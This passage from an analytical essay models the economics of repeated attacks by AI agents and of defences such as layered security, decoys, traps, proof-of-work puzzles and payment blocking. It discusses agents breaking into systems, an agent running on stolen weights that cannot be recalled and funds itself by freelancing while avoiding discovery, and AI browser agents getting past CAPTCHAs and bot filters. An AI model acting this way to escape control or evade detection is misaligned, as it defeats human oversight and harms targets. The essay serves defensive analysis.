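Such penalties fall on the company rather than the agent, but they give the company a reason to prevent future incidents. They could also make companies less willing to look for past ones. Anthropic discovered its break-ins through a voluntary review, and a company that expected a large fine might choose not to carry one out.

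### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can quickly withdraw a model that runs only on computers it controls. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos and Fable 5. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that Anthropic disabled commercial and public access within hours, although some American partners kept theirs. Anthropic was responding to a government order rather than an agent's failure, but the case shows how fast a company can act when it has to.

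Nobody can shut down every copy of a model once its weights have been stolen or published. If someone notices one copy misbehaving and shuts it down, copies on other people's computers can keep running. An agent running on such a model therefore loses only that copy and whatever accounts or equipment it was using, rather than every future attempt. It could replace lost copies much as Storm replaced blacklisted computers.

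OpenAI expects that many other models, including openly available ones, will soon be as capable as those in its incident. The ability to retrain or withdraw a model would then protect against only some of the agents able to do serious harm.

### An agent that pays its own way

An agent outside its developer's control would have to pay for its computing or take it from someone else. Stakenborg, whose cost model covers agents that fail at long tasks, considered an agent that supports itself by freelancing, with a second AI checking its work. To get started, it would need a plausible online presence, a way to receive payments and some clients. Stakenborg treated this as one plan that would take a person 160 hours.

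If a model has a 40-hour horizon, as the latest models may, and Hamilton's κ is 0.7, the plan works 16 percent of the time. Ten independent tries give an 83 percent chance of at least one success.

The 83 percent assumes that the agent can always try again. In practice, a freelance site might close its accounts, a bank might question its payments, or the company supplying the model might discover what it was doing. If each failure has a 20 percent chance of ending the effort, the chance of success within ten tries is

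p/(p + (1 − p)q) × [1 − ((1 − p)(1 − q))¹⁰],

which is about 48 percent. The first part is the race formula, and the second allows for the limit of ten tries.

Stakenborg also gives a success rate of 12.5 percent for what appears to be the same plan. Under Ord's constant failure rate it would be 6.25 percent. Both make a considerable difference:

| Success rate per try | No failure ends the effort | 20% chance that a failure ends it | 50% chance that a failure ends it |
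|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 83% | 48% | 28% |
| 12.5% | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| 6.25% | 48% | 24% | 12% |

These figures are probably too high, because ten tries at the same plan are unlikely to be independent. An agent that can't persuade a bank to open an account may fail at that point every time.

The agent would still risk exposure after starting the business. Stakenborg calculates that an established agent could earn $2 million to $3 million a year by selling week-long jobs for up to $6,000 each. The second AI would catch fewer than half of the failures, so only 64 percent of the delivered work would be good. Stakenborg's profit figures imply about 60 jobs a month, around 22 of them bad.

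Some dissatisfied clients would leave, which Stakenborg's model allows for, but others might ask who had done the work. If each bad job had a 1 percent chance of getting the agent discovered and shut down, the business would have a 7 percent chance of surviving its first year. If the risk per bad job were 0.1 percent, the chance of surviving would be 77 percent. Nobody has measured this risk, and Stakenborg's estimate of the agent's income depends heavily on it.

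## Which defences make repeated attempts unprofitable?

A defender can make an attack unprofitable by changing any of the quantities that determine its profit. Filters and passwords lower the success rate, p, and blocking payments lowers the net gain, G. Charging for attempts raises their cost, C. Decoys lower the victim density, d, while traps raise q, the chance that somebody notices a failure. All of these defences can also burden innocent people.

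A defence doesn't have to stop every attempt. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, state the break-even rule from the defender's side: attacks stop paying once the chance of stopping one exceeds

1 − (cost of an attempt)/(benefit of a success).

If a ransom is worth $2 million and human labour makes each attempt cost $970, the attacker breaks even when about one attempt in 2,000 succeeds. The Cairn agents cost an estimated $5 per target, so they break even at one in 400,000. Making attacks by cheap agents unprofitable therefore requires much better defences, even if the agents are no better than people at breaking in.

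### Adding layers

Companies rarely rely on one defence. An intruder may have to get past a password, a firewall, antivirus software, restricted permissions and a system that flags unusual behaviour. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) calculated how well such layers hold up against very large numbers of AI attackers.

Suppose that there are m layers, and that each fails to stop an attempt with probability b. An attempt gets through all of them with probability bᵐ. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n gets through is

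1 − (1 − bᵐ)ⁿ.

In Lohn's example the layers are weak, each failing 43 percent of the time:

| Layers | One attempt gets through | At least one of 5 | At least one of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 5 | 64% | Almost certain |
| 10 | 1 in 4,600 | 0.1% | Almost certain |
| 15 | 1 in 310,000 | Under 0.01% | 96% |
| 20 | 1 in 21 million | Under 0.01% | 4.6% |
| 25 | 1 in 1.5 billion | Under 0.01% | 0.07% |

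Ten layers of defence keep the chance of a breach at 0.1 percent against five attempts, and 25 layers keep it slightly lower against a million. Each new layer multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by 2.3, so three extra layers more than offset a tenfold increase in attempts. To withstand a million attempts, the defender could instead keep ten layers and strengthen them until each fails only 13 percent of the time.

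Making the attack unprofitable takes fewer layers than keeping every attacker out. For the $2 million ransom, 10 of these layers are enough if an attempt costs $970, and 16 are enough if it costs $5.

### Attackers who learn from failure

In that calculation every attempt starts from scratch. Lohn also considered an attacker who can always get past a layer after breaking it once. If each try at a layer succeeds with probability b, this attacker fails m(1 − b)/b times on average before breaking all m layers. With 25 layers and a 43 percent chance of breaking each one, that is 33 failures, compared with 1.5 billion attempts when starting from scratch.

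Layers can't keep this attacker out for long, but each failure gives the defenders a chance to notice and repair the damage. If they notice a share q of failures, Lohn's formula for the chance of breaking every layer unnoticed is

(1 − q)^(m(1 − b)/b).

In the main example, 100,000 separate attackers each face 15 layers of defence. Breaking a layer takes 20 attempts on average, of which 19 fail, and defenders notice 5 percent of failures. To succeed, an attacker must fail 285 times without being noticed, which happens in about one in 2.2 million campaigns. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 attackers succeeds is 4.4 percent.

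This figure is far too low, because it assumes that every attacker needs exactly 285 failures. Some will be lucky and need far fewer, and those are the ones most likely to escape notice. The chance of breaking a single layer before being noticed is b/(b + (1 − b)q), the same formula as for the race between success and notice. Here it is about 51 percent. The chance of breaking all 15 is about 1 in 22,000, so four or five of the 100,000 attackers should get through:

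| Defence | Chance of a breach by Lohn's formula | Allowing for luck |
|---|---|---|
| 15 layers, 5% of failures noticed | 4.4% | 99% |
| Twice as many layers | 2 in 100 million | 0.02% |
| Twice the share of failures noticed | 1 in 100 million | 1.2% |
| Twice as many attempts to break each layer | 1 in 100 million | 0.9% |

Bringing the risk below 5 percent takes 22 layers, not 15. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, because a modest number of extra layers offsets an enormous number of attackers.

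Lohn assumed that attackers don't share what they learn, since defenders might be listening. One person running 100,000 agents could share lessons among them without that worry. Together the agents would need only about 285 failures, and they might reach that number before anyone had repaired anything. But Lohn's model also leaves out a benefit to defenders, who can catch one attacker, change the stolen password, and so stop everyone else who had it.

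The attacker's speed relative to the defenders' also matters. In another version of the model, breaking each layer takes the attacker as long as defenders take, on average, to notice the attack. With 21 layers, the chance that any of a million attacks succeeds is 0.08 percent. If attackers become twice as fast and defenders don't speed up, about 28 of the million succeed. Lohn points out that defenders can slow attackers down by limiting transfers, locking accounts or requiring a person's approval for risky actions. These measures also make employees wait.

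### How independent are real layers?

The formula multiplies the layers' failure rates, which is correct only if getting past one layer doesn't make it easier to get past the next. Suppose one attempt in a million finds an administrator's password that switches off every layer. A million attempts then have at least a 63 percent chance of success, however many layers there are.

An experiment with websites shows how easily a stack of defences can amount to one. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, set up sites with different protections and sent scrapers, automated browsers and AI agents to them. One site combined four defences:

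- a file asking bots to stay away
- a filter on the name each browser gives for itself
- a computational puzzle
- a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs

Of 16 combinations of agent, model and settings, 12 failed to get into the site. All 12 had also failed against the CAPTCHA alone, or run out of time on it. None of the other three defences stopped any agent when used alone. The site therefore had only one effective layer of defence against AI agents, though it had several against simple scrapers.

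OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, both running the model Sonnet 4.5, got past every defence in the study. That model was several generations old by late 2026, so newer agents would probably do better.

Many targets have few layers of defence. Lohn's example is a web service that attackers can reach directly, protected perhaps by a firewall and a check on what users type. If two layers each fail 43 percent of the time, an attacker who tries five times has a 64 percent chance of getting through both at least once. A person talking to a scammer may be protected only by a spam filter, common sense and a cautious bank.

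Adding layers also burdens legitimate users. If each layer wrongly blocks 1 percent of what they try to do, ten layers block about 10 percent and 25 layers block 22 percent. Fayolle and colleagues warn that repeated CAPTCHAs could make a site much harder to use. AI might reduce this burden by checking alerts that people don't have time to check, so that defenders can run more layers and set them more strictly.

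### Decoys

Decoys are targets that look promising but yield nothing. They exploit the attacker's difficulty in telling good targets from bad ones. Herley suggested adding them because attackers are very sensitive to false positives when victims are rare.

With his weakest classifier and a gain 20 times the cost, reducing the density of viable targets from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 cut the share of the population victimised 45-fold. Reducing it from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million cut that share 3,500-fold. These figures overstate what decoys would do because they also reflect a tenfold drop in the number of real viable targets, which decoys leave unchanged. Decoys would cut the number of victims about 4.5-fold in the first case and 350-fold in the second, so victims would fall by more than the density does only where viable targets are already rare. Lowering the density tenfold would also take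 nine decoys for every person in the population.

Defenders need far fewer decoys if the decoys look like the best prospects. Suppose decoys get the same scores as viable targets, so the attacker is equally likely to pursue either. If there are k decoys for each viable target, each success comes with an average of k extra failures. If a success is worth G and each failure costs C, the decoys reduce the value of a success to G − kC. Once k reaches G/C, the attack can't make money at any score cutoff.

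Take the earlier population of a million people, of whom 100 are viable and would each bring in $2,000:

| Convincing decoys | Victims if a failure costs $100 | Victims if a failure costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 51 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 51 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 36 |
| 200,000 | 0 | 0 |

Two thousand decoys stop the expensive attack but barely affect the cheap one. The number of decoys needed grows without limit as the cost of a failure approaches zero. A spammer, for example, loses almost nothing by writing to an address that nobody reads.

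Some decoys also try to make each failure more expensive for the attacker. Scambaiters have long kept fraudsters busy with pointless correspondence, mostly for fun, and a chatbot can do the same to many fraudsters at once. Robinson and Edwards tested their automated system by measuring how much fraudsters engaged with it, but did not measure how much income the fraudsters lost. The method works best when the scammer is a person. If the scammer also uses a chatbot, the decoy wastes only a little computing, and the defender pays for computing too.

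AI Labyrinth, from the website security company Cloudflare, is a similar trap for AI crawlers. According to Fayolle and colleagues, it sends visitors already identified as bots to AI-generated pages, to waste their time and computing power. A crawler that Cloudflare mistakes for a human never sees those pages.

Botnets can contain decoys as well. Herley mentions Ford and Gordon's proposal that defenders let virtual machines join a botnet but block them from sending spam. Anyone renting the botnet would no longer know how much work it could do.

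Decoys mostly burden the people who run them, but honest people may come across them too. For instance, the fake advertisements that Park and colleagues placed on Craigslist could have wasted a real buyer's time.

### Traps that reveal the attacker

A decoy can still help against nearly free attempts if it reveals who is making them. This raises q, and cheap computing doesn't protect the attacker from the losses that follow exposure. A company might leave a false password where no employee has any reason to use it. Any attempt to log in with it would be a strong warning, with far fewer false alarms than monitoring ordinary work produces.

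Researchers already use this approach on AI crawlers. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) describes planting content on websites to work out which company's scraper has visited, even if the scraper hides its identity. Fayolle and colleagues recorded details of each visitor's connection and browser on their decoy websites, and could distinguish every AI agent they tested from human visitors and from the other agents. Settings meant to hide an agent often made it easier to detect.

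Traps are particularly useful against an agent with harmful aims of its own, because being caught can prevent all its future attempts. An agent that suspects traps might also pass up real opportunities to cause harm. Detection achieves much less against a criminal who can open another account.

### Charging for each attempt

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed that, instead of charging email senders a fee, the system should require their computers to solve a puzzle based on the message, the recipient and the time. Anyone could check the answer quickly, but nobody could save work by solving many puzzles together.

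A mail system could require senders to solve a puzzle for each message, such as finding a square root modulo a large prime number. Solving it takes many multiplications, while checking the answer takes one, so the puzzle might take 10 seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. Someone writing to a friend would hardly notice the delay, but a spammer would have to solve a new puzzle for every message. In Herley's terms, the puzzle turns a scalable attack into a per-target one by raising C.

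In 2004, Laurie and Clayton calculated in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable. Running a computer cost a spammer at most $1 a day. After allowing for the spammer's wages and a rise in the price of spam to a tenth of a cent per message, they found that each machine would have to be limited to 2,000 messages a day, so each puzzle would have to take about 43 seconds.

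Spammers could also use hijacked computers. If every message required solving a puzzle and criminals controlled a million machines, each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds to reduce spam to 1 percent of legitimate email. Each machine could then send 250 messages a day. The average legitimate sender's machine sent about 60, which leaves little room for people who send more than average. Using records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton estimated that hourly limits would inconvenience between 5 and 13 percent of legitimate senders.

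The economic part of this argument now looks weaker. Laurie and Clayton assumed that about one spam message in 33,000 led to a sale, but Storm's pharmacy campaign made only one sale per 12.4 million messages. A spammer who earned $3.93 per million messages and paid $1 a day for each computer would lose money if the puzzle for each message took more than about a third of a second.

Hijacked computers are a much more serious problem. The pharmacy campaign averaged about 240 messages a day for each of the 75,869 Storm workers in that study, just under the limit of 250 that a 346-second puzzle would impose. Storm's owners could have solved even these puzzles by running the infected computers almost nonstop. Honest senders would have faced the same delay on every email.

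Dwork and Naor had planned exemptions for some honest senders. Recipients could let friends and mailing lists skip the puzzle, and a central authority could let approved bulk mail skip it for a fee. Laurie and Clayton allowed for mailing lists in their calculations, but thought that many more exemptions would make the system complicated and fragile.

### Puzzles against AI crawlers

Computational postage never became common for email, but websites have revived it to keep out AI crawlers. The best-known system is Anubis. *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* describes it as following the basic idea of hashcash, an email puzzle from the 1990s. The visitor's browser tries numbers until a standard calculation gives a result that starts with enough zeros. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) still presents such puzzles as a way to make large-scale abuse more expensive.

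Ormandy calculated in *Anubis* that the default puzzle takes about 65,000 tries on average, while a free cloud computer can make about 2 million a second. One solution gives access to a site for a week. Ormandy counted 11,508 people who had bookmarked the project online and treated each as one protected site. Solving the puzzles for all of those sites would take about six minutes. That is a negligible amount of computing for an AI company, while people with old or unusual devices complain that they can't get through.

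Anubis still stops a lot of traffic. The blog Ramblings of a Tampa engineer (2026) reports that one installation issued about 468,000 puzzles in roughly six hours, and visitors solved only 1,479, or about 0.3 percent. The average solution took 367 milliseconds. At that speed, one computer could have solved all 468,000 in two days, so the price of computing can't explain why visitors solved so few.

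More likely, most of the bots couldn't run the puzzle at all. Duke University Libraries, which started using Anubis in June 2025, says Anubis makes the visitor's computer run a little JavaScript, which bots usually can't do. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, Anubis stopped all three simple scrapers but none of the automated browsers or AI agents. Anubis also checks the name a browser reports for itself, which may have helped it catch the scrapers. So in practice, Anubis lowers p for crude bots much more than it raises C for capable ones.

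Filtering out bots seems to do little harm to honest visitors on some sites. A contributor to *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, a discussion among academic publishers, reports 60 to 70 percent less traffic and no complaints from blocked readers, though people who can't open a page may not bother to complain. The contributor also says that some journals must show funders how many visitors they have, and that their figures are no longer comparable with those of journals that don't filter out bots.

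Puzzles have even less effect on an agent that is trying to break in. If a computer costs $1 a day, a puzzle would have to occupy it for five days to double the Cairn agents' cost of $5 per target. An agent pursuing its own aims wouldn't be paying for the computing anyway.

Defenders can instead raise the price of something that attackers buy and honest people don't. Google (2015) reports making its accounts 30 to 40 percent more expensive on the black market by studying what criminals need to register them in bulk. If accounts were an attacker's only expense, this would reduce revenue per dollar spent about as much as losing a quarter of all successes. An attack that had been earning several times its costs would still be profitable.

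### Blocking the money

Spam sellers need customers to be able to pay them. *Priceless*, by McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, describes research that tries to disrupt these payments instead of blocking each kind of advertising. This approach looked promising because three banks handled almost all the sales that Levchenko and colleagues traced. Blocking payments lowers G, and it works just as well when sending messages is free.

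A shop that loses its merchant account can't take cards until it finds another, which takes at least five days. If each account lasts a month, the shop is without one about 14 percent of the time. If investigators get each account closed after five days, that rises to 50 percent. They can often identify the shop's bank by placing a single order.

An operation as large as Storm could have lost half its sales and still made a profit. By the earlier estimate, its owners earned $3.93 and spent 67 cents per million messages, so blocking would have had to stop about 83 percent of sales before they lost money. A smaller seller with higher costs would have given up after losing a much smaller share of its sales.

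There is some evidence that the approach works. Google listed the disruption of payments to illegal pharmacies and counterfeit software shops among the successes of its academic partners. But other spam sellers stayed in business. *Spam Trail Leads to China's Three Largest Banks* (Simonite, 2016) reports that China's three largest banks handled 97 percent of a researcher's 300 purchases of fake luxury goods. Five years after the original study, payments in this trade still depended on very few banks, which were still accepting them.

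If a seller's bank won't act, payments can be blocked on the customer's side. Discover's *How to Stop Spammers* describes a proposal for Visa and Mastercard to refuse any payment to a known spammer's account. Card companies already block some payments for online gambling. The article notes the risk to civil liberties. A mistake could also deprive an honest shop of most of its income.

Blocking card payments does little against criminals who steal cryptocurrency or demand ransoms in it, and nothing against spies or an agent whose only goal is to copy itself. But it could stop an agent that had to fund itself by freelancing.

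### Keeping up with cheaper attempts

The defences differ greatly in how well they can respond when AI makes attempts cheaper. Suppose that an attack just breaks even at $100 per attempt, and the cost then falls to $1. Each defence alone would have to change by roughly this much to stop the attack from paying:

| Defence | Quantity changed | Change needed | Who else bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
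| Layers | p | Six more layers that each fail 43% of the time | Legitimate users whom the layers delay or block |
| Convincing decoys | d | 100 times as many | Whoever runs them, and honest people who find them |
| Traps | q | A 1% chance that a failure costs the attacker $9,900 | Staff who investigate alerts |
| Charging for attempts | C | A $99 charge per attempt | Every honest user who must also pay |
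| Blocking payments | G | Blocking 99% of the proceeds | Honest sellers whom banks cut off by mistake |

Few defenders could make any of these changes alone, except perhaps adding the extra layers. But smaller changes can be combined, and their effects on profit multiply. Three more layers would cut the success rate about 12.6-fold. If banks also blocked three-quarters of the proceeds and defenders doubled the cost of an attempt, the combined effect would be about a hundredfold.
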